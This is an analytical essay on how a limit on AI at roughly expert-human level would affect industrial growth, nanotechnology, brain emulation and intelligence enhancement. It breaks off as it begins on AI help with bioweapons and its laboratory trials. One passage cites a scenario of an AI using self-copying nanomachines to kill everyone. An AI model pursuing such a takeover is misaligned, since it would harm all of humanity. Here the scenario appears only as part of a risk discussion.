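Binder does not expect minerals to stop growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could afford to spend several times as much on it. The average copper ore mined has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. If the economy grew tenfold, a tonne of copper would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

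Binder's solar design would run short of rarer elements first. Its perovskite layers contain caesium, and known reserves would run out at about 60 TW, before today's energy supply had doubled twice. He thinks perovskites without caesium should be possible. The design needs about 0.9 tonnes of copper per megawatt, compared with about 5.5 tonnes for an ordinary solar farm by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures.

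Binder's panels would cover only about 0.3% of the world's land if they supplied all of today's energy. But if output doubled every year, the maximum under Plan A, and energy use grew in step, the panels would cover all land after 8.4 years. Long before then, people would have to use less energy for each unit of output, or put panels on the oceans or in space.

Permits are harder to put into the calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse give lead times of one to three years for power plants and advanced factories, excluding the time needed to get permits. The fastest builders are much faster than that. Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. A two-year wait for a permit is less damaging than two years of construction, because the owner can apply before buying any materials. AI could prepare thousands of applications in advance. The officials and courts that handle them would then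 limit the pace of construction, unless governments let AI do that work too.

Binder expects competition between countries to weaken such rules. If one country banned automated factories, another would build them. With output doubling every year, a two-year lead would give the second country four times the industrial output of the first, including weapons. He may be right about countries acting alone. A cap on growth like Plan A's would need nearly every industrial country to join and stay in.

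A shortage of skilled labour already holds back solar power. A founder of Charge Robotics, which builds portable assembly lines for solar farms, told MIT News that each of the largest American solar companies had named labour shortages as its main obstacle to growth. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but robots are already installing panels. Notebookcheck reports that the power company AES has installed 100 megawatts of panels in California with its Maximo robots. According to AES, each robot places more than one panel a minute, about twice the usual speed, and cuts total labour by roughly half.

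If each panel produces 500 watts at its peak, one robot installing a panel a minute around the clock could install about 260 megawatts a year, and fewer than 4,000 robots could install a terawatt a year. But people still have to do half the work of installation, including operating Maximo, which takes two people. Halving the labour lets the same workforce build twice as much. To grow further, the company has to hire more people or automate the remaining work.

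The remaining tasks tend to be less repetitive, and robots are still clumsy at them, though current ones can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder argues that the main obstacle is control, because people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work, such as handling radioactive material, since the 1940s. That is good evidence about the hardware but weaker evidence that a TED-AI would be dexterous from the start, because its definition covers cognitive tasks and, as Forethought points out, data on physical work is expensive to collect. A large number of TED-AIs could do the missing research, but they would have to test much of it on real robots.

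There are also few robots to begin with. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, 30 times the current output of roughly 17,000. Production of all types of robots has been doubling about every three years on average. At that pace, humanoid production would take 25 years to reach five million a year. Binder's forecast of 20 million robots within about four years therefore depends on investors building new factories for gears and other parts as soon as they see the profits.

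Computer chips could be a similar problem. One reader of Binder's first article argued that chipmaking is so complex and has such long lead times that extra money might not speed it up enough. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but he conceded that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his tables.

### Which parts need new science

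Yearly doubling needs no scientific discovery beyond human-level AI and robots it can control well. Binder's calculation leaves out research, and the work is mining, smelting, machining and construction that people already know how to do. A limit set at TED-AI would still allow nearly all of this growth.

Doubling the power system in weeks does need new materials. Perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but Binder's film must keep working outdoors for a year. His batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it as the iron rusts. They rely on a catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Robots could test thousands of films and catalysts at once, and heat or strong light can make some of them age faster, but the best ones would still have to run for a year to confirm that they last. The catalyst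 matters less than the film, since a simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency only from about 55% to 50%.

Fusion power, which would release energy by joining light atoms, is much harder to speed up in this way. Binder considers it speculative and expects its large plants to take even longer to build than today's nuclear reactors. Developers can test a thousand small pieces of film at once, but they may need the results from one large fusion reactor before they can design the next. If they need three reactors in a row, and each takes six years to build and one year to test, the programme would take 21 years. If robots could build each reactor in one year, the programme would take six years. A smarter AI would save more time only if its simulations were good enough for developers to skip a reactor.

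A limit that allowed only tool AI would give up more of AI's economic benefits than one set at TED-AI, because factories without human workers need AI that can act for long periods without direction. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a world of AI agents with a world of AI tools. In its simulations, annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher with agents, and GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large. The median difference in growth is 2.6 points, so a minority of very fast-growing runs pulls up the average.

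Tools could still help people produce more. Forethought imagines AI that watches manual workers through cameras and advises them in real time. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers who move to manual jobs. That seems far too high for heavy industry. A smelter's output depends mainly on its size, so better advice to its operators would not triple it.

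## Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology, like Binder's factories, would copy itself. The factories would use methods that engineers already know, but nobody has yet made molecular nanotechnology's basic method work on a useful scale. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea most fully in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would move a reactive molecule to a chosen position and press it into place, so that it bonds only there. He calls this mechanosynthesis.

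In letters printed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler summarised the factory's design. The smallest devices would join molecules into tiny parts. Conveyors would carry these to larger devices, which would assemble them into larger parts, and so on up to products big enough to see. The factory might fit on a desk and could build more factories like itself. Drexler expects it to be extremely productive, because moving parts a million times smaller can work a million times as often.

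A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> carbon atoms. One device placing two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would take 800 million years to build that gram. Drexler thinks about that speed is possible. Seven trillion devices would take an hour. Nobody could make that many one by one, but if each device could copy itself, one would become seven trillion after about 43 doublings.

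Molecular nanotechnology has become the standard example of something that superintelligence would invent quickly and people would not. Cotra, in a forecast quoted by Denain and Ho, counts it among the "truly sci-fi technologies" that superhuman AI will probably develop within a year or two. She also expects these AIs to develop more powerful successors in that time, so she is not predicting what AI held at one level could do. Others cite the technology as a danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, imagined an AI that builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread on the wind and strike everyone at once.

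### The argument over chemistry

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought such machines were impossible. He argued that a machine would have to control many atoms at once during a reaction, and that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit around them and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers, and that because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to each other, a machine only has to bring the right molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do in living cells.

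Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that nothing working in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes and would work without a liquid. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would then usually cause a reaction other than the intended one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

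By the end, they disagreed about how many reactions a machine could control by position alone, which was a question for experiments. Three years later, a committee reviewing American nanotechnology research came to much the same view in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee found Drexler's proposal hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of its central ideas. It thought nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions would work, how fast, how efficiently or with how many errors. Calculations could show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it.

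The committee compared this work to Tsiolkovsky's rocket paper and to studies of space elevators. Rockets later flew, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison leaves open whether molecular nanotechnology will work.

### From xenon atoms to carbon chains

In 1990, researchers at IBM used a microscope probe to slide xenon atoms across a surface and spell the company's initials. Others have since folded DNA into cubes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. Biologists have redesigned proteins to detect explosives, and fitted a natural protein motor with a chemical switch that stops and restarts it. None of these comes close to a machine that builds solid objects from molecules, although DNA and proteins assemble themselves in enormous numbers, at a scale probe microscopes cannot match.

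In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, the computational physicist titotal (2023) traced what had happened to the Nanofactory Collaboration. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who led the collaboration from the early 2000s, planned to build with diamond because it is stiff and strong, and hoped to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

Most of the project's work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool has to bond to the pair to carry it, and then that bond has to break at the right moment. In the simulation, the better of two versions failed four times out of five. In a later simulation the tool worked every time, but titotal doubts that result. The project's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few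 poor images of its surface. Without clear images, the team couldn't tell whether an atom had landed in the right place, so it switched to silicon.

titotal concluded that the research was "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all. But the work had continued inside a company. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory Corporation in 2017, according to a biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of its recent papers.

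An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface. The atoms at the end of the tip can shift during an experiment, which makes the tip an unreliable tool. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed this arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip over tall molecules standing on a second silicon surface. They used each molecule both to image the chip and to react with it.

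In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used molecules that each carried two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. They cleared two hydrogen atoms from the target site on a silicon chip and removed the iodine with a voltage. Then they switched the voltage off and brought the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond formed. When they drew the surfaces apart, the carbon stayed on the chip. They placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X, and extended other pairs into chains of four atoms. They worked in a vacuum at −269°C.

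Building two four-atom chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. Together that gives about a 70% chance of completing the pattern without a mistake. If every placement succeeded 93% of the time, the chance of getting a hundred right in a row would be

0.93<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.07%

A factory part might need millions of placements, so the machine must either make far fewer mistakes or find and fix the ones it makes. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, took a small step toward fixing mistakes when they noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it. They also redesigned the tool to pull silicon atoms off the surface, and it did so in all 163 attempts. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

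These results make part of titotal's critique out of date. It described placing even one pair of carbon atoms as too hard, and CBN has done that, though on silicon rather than diamond. In a 2026 assessment, Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* finds "substantial support" for Drexler in the results. Biostasis covers cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them. Revival would probably require molecular repair, so Biostasis has reason to welcome the results. It is right that mechanical positioning can control some reactions. But Smalley allowed for a short list of reactions that worked, and the list is still short. The reactions from these experiments also all come from one company, which has filed patents and keeps its data private.

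Chipmakers have their own reasons to want this technology. In *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*, Randall (2025) of Zyvex Labs points out that making ever smaller features has become so expensive that only a few companies can still do it. Randall thinks mechanosynthesis is the most likely way to build with atomic precision instead.

### Whether thinking can replace the experiments

titotal expected AI to help with simulations and with running microscopes, but not to remove the main delays. People would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI that relied on them would work at human speed, and one that didn't would first need an automated laboratory, which titotal thought would probably take more than a few years to build.

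One commenter under the post objected that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could do with a whole country's help, and suggested that they might set up an automated laboratory in a year or two. The commenter gave about a 50% chance that some very powerful kind of nanofactory is possible, but only 5% for one made of diamond-like material. titotal was more than 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, but gave a diamond one no more than a 10% chance. The two therefore disagreed less than it seemed, and much of their disagreement was about time.

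Another commenter noted that stiffness would let diamond machines work with atomic precision. Softer machines would make more errors and need constant repair, as living cells do. When the post appeared on the forum LessWrong, a user called Max H took "diamondoid bacteria" to mean engineered organisms that could use industrial materials such as carbon nanotubes. He thought people could probably develop these without AI, in which case human-level AI could too, perhaps much faster.

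Veedrac, another user, argued that the difficulties humans have had are little evidence of what a superintelligence could do, and that a better argument against nanofactories would show, for example, that they need more energy than is available. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls nanofactories impossible, but titotal's estimate was mostly about how long the work would take.

Much then depends on simulation. The most accurate methods can take time proportional to the seventh power of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take 128 times as long. Veedrac replied that predicting protein shapes is also extremely hard in the worst case, yet AI now does it well. But AlphaFold learned from decades of measurements of protein structures, and nobody has a comparable record of mechanical reactions.

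CBN's results show both the value and the limits of calculation. When the surfaces move apart, the carbon's bond to either the tool or the chip can break. Calculations put the two bonds within about 1% of each other in strength, too close to predict which would break. In practice, the bond to the tool nearly always broke when the team had prepared the site with hydrogen, but on bare silicon the same tool left its carbon behind only 54% of the time. Calculation did help with the redesign. It suggested that replacing the tool's germanium atom with carbon would strengthen the bond, and the new tool never lost its carbon in the tests.

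### What remains to be done

The table sorts the main unsolved steps by the kind of work they need. Enough copies of a human-level AI could speed up the steps in the middle column.

| Step | Calculation and design | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of reaction | Propose tools and rank them by simulation | Make each tool and see which bonds break |
| Fewer errors | Plan the tool's path and spot mistakes in images | Repeat each reaction enough times to measure rare failures |
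| Reusable tools | Work out how to reload them | Check how many cycles a tool survives |
| Solid three-dimensional parts | Find a safe order for placing atoms | See whether half-finished parts keep their shape |
| Many tools working at once | Design the arms, motors and controls | Build them and find out why they jam |
| A factory that copies itself | Make all the parts work as one system | Run it until something wears out |

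Some of the experiments would be easy to run in parallel. To be 95% confident that a reaction fails less than once in a million times, researchers would need about three million successes in a row. If each trial took a minute, one microscope would need almost six years, but a thousand would need about two days.

The sequence of machines would be harder to shorten. Drexler expected people to start with simple molecular machines and use each generation to build a more precise one. Nobody can test the third generation before the second exists. If reaching a nanofactory took ten generations and each took a year to build and debug, the project would last ten years however many AIs worked on it. If each took two months, it would last 20 months, which would fit Cotra's forecast.

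Two months is not obviously impossible. Drug trials take years partly because diseases develop slowly, but these reactions finish almost instantly. Most of the delay comes from making molecules, preparing clean surfaces and repairing equipment, and robots under AI control could do much of that faster. titotal's estimate of 60 years is a guess about the pace of human research, so it is a poor guide to what a billion TED-AIs could do. But a year or two would leave almost no time to build the automated laboratories or to recover from a generation that didn't work.

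### From expert-level AI to smarter AI

Denain and Ho infer that if a billion TED-AIs could build a nanofactory, a billion smarter AIs could too. The inference holds even if nobody understands how a superintelligence would think, because smarter AIs with the same speed and equipment could at least follow the same plan.

Even if a billion TED-AIs would fail, smarter AIs might succeed, depending on the obstacle. If nanofactories are physically impossible, no AI will build one. If the necessary experiments take 20 years no matter who plans them, a superintelligence will have to wait too. But if the TED-AIs would fail because they lacked an idea, such as a way to simulate reactions accurately enough to skip most of the experiments, a superintelligence might find it.

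A thought experiment posted on LessWrong by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests how much thinking such a shortcut could take. He imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with perfect memories but almost no experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of working out how to build the technology. That is 10<sup>13</sup> person-years of thought. A billion TED-AIs running at ten times human speed would need a thousand years to match it, so they would do better to run experiments. A superintelligence might need far less thought, and limiting AI to TED-AI level would rule out that route.

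Therefore, even if Cotra is right about superhuman AI, TED-AIs would not necessarily fail. They might build the same factories some years later, in which case the limit would have delayed nanotechnology by that many years.

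## Brain emulation and human intelligence enhancement

Some people who want a long halt on AI would use the time to produce minds smarter than any alive today, and have them build superintelligence. These could be people with enhanced intelligence or brain emulations, which are computer models of particular brains detailed enough to behave as those brains would. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) describes an indefinite halt, called Plan S, that might end once either exists. How long such a halt would last depends partly on how much the AI systems still permitted could speed up this research.

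### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate that person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation reproduces the processes inside the brain, so it would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

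To emulate a brain, researchers need to map its wiring, record its activity, and run a model that combines the two. The table shows how far they had got by 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, about ten times over | About half | Basic movement |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye and swimming reflexes |
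| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1 million | Small patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.0001% | Tiny regions only | Feasibility tests only |

In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by Google, the research institute Janelia and partners.

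### Mapping the wiring

To map a brain, researchers preserve it with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two separate ones, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that these corrections take 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches.

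Checking the tracing of neurons used to be the main cost of mapping a mouse brain. A 2023 report by the research charity Wellcome estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, that checking the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the project could take up to 17 years. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognize realistic shapes and reject implausible joins. It cuts human checking about 80-fold, which would reduce Wellcome's estimate for checking to between $90 million and $260 million, about as much as the imaging.

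Imaging is getting cheaper too. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to as much as 20 times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections. The non-profit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbours easier to tell apart. With all three advances, Schons thinks a mouse map would take about five years and $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a mouse map would cost $70 million and a human map $86 billion.

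These savings required only narrow AI, which nearly any capability limit would allow. But better tracing cannot recover information that the images lack. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons but very little of the chemistry that helps determine how strongly one neuron affects another, such as which receptors sit at each connection. Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm since 1986, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated the worm.

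### Recording activity and running the model

Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing information, but they are much harder to scale up than maps. Researchers can image a dead brain under a microscope for years, but in a living one, light scatters before it reaches deep tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a full recording would have to capture all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which is 700 times as much data.

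Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammal brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They suggest learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then using those rules to infer what can't be recorded in larger brains. This might work, but nobody has shown that it does.

The models are still crude. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, fed simulated sugar signals into a model with the exact wiring of a fly's brain, and the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the group switched off most of the model's neurons to keep them from interfering. That year, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120th of real speed. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, so the simulation mainly tested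 the computers.

Nearly all these models also leave out learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo whose author relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for the calculations, identifies this as the critical uncertainty. Scientists understand quite well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. They know far less about how its connections change over hours and days, partly because imaging those connections under a microscope destroys the tissue, so it can be done only once. Without these changes, an emulation might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form new memories.

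### How soon an emulated person could exist

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish brain within three to eight years. He estimates that a mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a human one tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. He says the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. The first human emulations would combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any particular person's.

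He doubts that AI will shorten this by much, because the project has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. The memo is more optimistic. It estimates that if superintelligent AI existed tomorrow, an emulation would take at least about a year, or six months if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion. Scanning one human brain within a year would require some 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

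The two forecasts differ mostly in what they assume about money and AI. Large numbers of TED-AIs could design the experiments, organise the factories and trace the neurons about as well as a superintelligence could, and the chemistry would take equally long for both. A superintelligence might be much better at working out the rules of learning. Simulating a connection molecule by molecule currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as measuring a real one, and a good enough shortcut would replace many experiments. So with TED-AI, an emulation seems possible within several years of a well-funded start, though nobody has estimated this case in detail. If a halt froze AI at today's level, Schons's dates would be a better guide.

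Emulated people would also be expensive to run. The memo estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end chips to think at normal human speed. In Denain and Ho's example, an AI that can replace any remote worker needs only one chip. So nobody would choose emulations for cheap labour. Their advantages would be that they might share human values, and that people could copy them and eventually speed them up. An emulation running a hundred times faster than a person would be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so anyone drafting a capability limit would have to decide whether emulations count as AI.

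### Choosing and changing embryos

Enhancement avoids most of these difficulties because it starts from a brain that already works. Embryo selection is the method closest to use. Parents who conceive by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, and a company can score each one by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Nucleus Genomics sells predictions of height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

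The expected gain in IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is roughly

gain = 15 × m × √(R²/2)

Choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for IQ would add about 15 × m × √(R²/2) IQ points. IQ tests are scaled so that 15 points are one standard deviation. R² is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts, and it is halved because siblings share much of their DNA. The number of standard deviations by which the best embryo typically exceeds the average one is m, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives 10% as the average R² for such scores across traits. With that figure, choosing among five embryos would add about four points and choosing among ten about five.

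Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, which seems likely, choosing the highest-scoring embryo would gain only about seven points over picking at random. For the gap to be that large, the score would have to predict about 19% of the variation in IQ between people.

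The true gain could be smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early studies sometimes picked up genes that were merely common in well-off families, so researchers have to test a score on siblings to see how much of its accuracy remains. Most of the data comes from people of European ancestry, and predictions for everyone else are less accurate. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or medical value of this kind of screening.

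A gain of five or even ten IQ points would be useful to a child, but advocates of a halt want researchers with gains of several standard deviations. To gain 30 points using a polygenic score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ, parents would need an embryo whose score is about nine standard deviations above the average for their embryos, which is rarer than one in a billion billion.

Larger gains would require germline engineering, which gives an egg, sperm or embryo many favourable variants at once. Scientists might edit the variants in, or select repeatedly among cells in the laboratory before making an embryo. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* thought that, in the first generation, this was very likely to add two standard deviations (30 IQ points) and fairly likely to add three to six. These are guesses, since nobody has tried it. The commenter's main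 doubt was whether the benefits of many variants would keep adding up or level off.

Editing also requires more scientific knowledge than selection does. A variant may predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit it along with another variant that affects intelligence, in which case editing it would achieve nothing. Porneso notes that almost all the variants in these scores lie in DNA with no known function, and that it is hard to tell which ones are causal. AI could help a good deal with this by analysing genetic data from millions of people. The editing itself is further off. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Anomaly, of the screening company Herasight, says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

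### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would be quicker if it worked. An influential LessWrong post proposed editing the genes in adult brain cells. kman, who co-wrote the post, now calls it "very overly optimistic" and thinks the idea needs big breakthroughs in editing and in getting the editing tools into the brain, but he still wants a large project to attempt them. Another commenter doubted that adult brains would respond much even if the editing worked, because many connections become fixed after childhood and genes linked to intelligence may have most of their effect while the brain is growing.

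Implants face the same difficulty. They read or stimulate neurons through electrodes, typically recording up to about 1,000 neurons at a time. They could help a paralysed person type, but it is much less clear what signals would make someone better at philosophy or mathematics. Supporters have suggested linking several people's brains, adding artificial connections between distant parts of one brain, or attaching brain tissue grown in a laboratory. The commenter who listed these ideas considered them all speculative. When someone else asked what would happen if implants raised intelligence by three or four standard deviations, one of the scenario's writers replied that he didn't expect them to.

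The evidence is weakest for drugs. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 LessWrong post, urged people to enhance themselves before they lost control of AI. In the comments, an enthusiast for enhancement drugs complained that almost nobody had properly studied their effects on mental control. Better sleep and less pollution would probably help many people think more clearly, but they would only restore abilities people already have.

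Adult methods have the advantage of giving an AI-assisted research programme faster results. A volunteer can take a reasoning test a few weeks after starting a drug, so researchers could try many drugs in the time it takes to learn whether one edited embryo has become a clever child. Even so, a commenter under *We have to Upgrade* thought that a method already working in chimpanzees would need about 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and trials before people could use it.

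### Waiting for children to grow up

AI cannot shorten childhood. Suppose germline engineering takes ten more years to develop, the children take 20 years to grow up, and they need another five to become expert researchers, for a total of 35 years. If AI cut the development time to one year, the total would still be 26 years.

Caution could add further delay. Nobody would know whether the first children were healthy, or much cleverer than their parents, until they were several years old. If governments allowed only a small trial at first and waited until those children were ten before permitting more, most of the enhanced researchers would arrive a decade later. Regulators might skip the wait if a smarter AI could predict the results from the genome, but the AI would need to learn from data on such children.

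The delay in the AI Futures Project's plan ends in 2040, when a child conceived at the start of 2027 would be only 12. Germline engineering therefore matters only to people who want a much longer delay.

### What a longer halt would be for

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the scenario's description of Plan S did not include human enhancement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that he thought enhancement was less important than others did. He said a few decades could also bring better public understanding of AI, reliable lie detectors, and rules that make developers prove their systems safe. He added that enhancement could backfire. Enhanced children might grow up to race towards superintelligence, and get there faster because they were cleverer. Or a million people might use brain implants that made them slightly insane while scientists were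 still working on a safer version.

The commenter found the other improvements much weaker. People three standard deviations less intelligent than today's would probably never notice the dangers of superintelligence, even if they managed to build it, and people three standard deviations more intelligent might see options that nobody now can. The commenter also thought that making superintelligence safe could be far harder than Kokotajlo assumed, perhaps as far beyond present knowledge as a Moon landing was for the ancient Greeks. He or she guessed that Kokotajlo preferred a shorter delay partly because he did not see what people would do with a longer one, and answered that enhancement "is what we'd do differently with the extra time".

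Kokotajlo had been imagining a small group of geniuses. He agreed that raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations would be a much bigger change, but he thought it almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even if a ban on AI development held for a century. Most people would first have to stop finding the technology abhorrent, which he thought would take until the first enhanced children had grown up. He also pointed out that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are highly intelligent and are racing anyway.

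Public attitudes may be less of an obstacle than he expects. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two hypothetical embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But choosing in a survey is much easier than going through IVF, and screening is a smaller step than editing.

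Kokotajlo's dates hold even if everyone comes to accept enhancement. If every baby born from 2040 onwards were enhanced, the first would turn 20 in 2060, and enhanced people would not make up half of all adults aged 20 to 80 until around 2090. Waiting for a wiser population before building superintelligence would therefore require a halt of at least half a century.

A halt meant to produce a few thousand exceptional researchers could be shorter, perhaps 25 to 40 years. But governments couldn't decide what the children would do with their lives. If one in a hundred chose to work on AI safety, producing a thousand safety researchers would take 100,000 enhanced births. Some of the others might well want to build AI. The commenter expected most enhanced people to oppose a race. While the halt held, anyone who wanted to race would also have to break the law. Kokotajlo's worry is more serious if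 the halt collapses after the children have grown up, because both sides would then have smarter people.

### Ethical and safety objections

Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, finds it sinister even for parents to select the embryos they consider most genetically acceptable. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that screening companies push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. A programme to breed AI researchers would go further, because it would create people for a purpose they never agreed to. Advocates could answer that the children would only have to grow up healthy and clever, but a government that had halted AI to wait for them might find it hard to let them choose other work.

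Another objection is inequality. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Public funding could cover the price, but the genetic scores would still work best for people of European ancestry. Correcting that would take much more genetic data from people of other ancestries.

Emulation raises different problems. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated person would be a mostly safe form of advanced AI, in that they would have human values, but warns that they would also be very powerful and cut off from humanity. It argues that the research is likely to do great harm even if the emulations themselves would not. A commenter under *We have to Upgrade* suggests this could happen if scientists learned how parts of the brain work and used those methods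 to build a new kind of AI before they could emulate anyone. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That is reassuring at today's budgets, but less so if a halt on AI made emulation one of the world's main scientific projects.

An emulation's values might not stay human either. If its rules of learning were slightly wrong, it would probably drift away from the original person, according to the memo, as long-term use of a drug can alter someone's emotions and personality. An emulated scientist chosen for good judgement could lose that judgement after months of work, and short tests would not reveal the problem.

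## Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Weapons face fewer of the delays that slow medicine, industry or brain emulation, because their makers don't need a regulator's approval or millions of customers. A single success could also do enormous damage. AI well short of superintelligence can already help with biological attacks and cyberattacks, though so far it has changed hacking far more than biology.

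### Trials of AI help with biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI. But laboratory work also requires practised manual skill and observation, which a written test doesn't measure.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus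 from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a separate survey in which 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 people with excellent forecasting records predicted the result.

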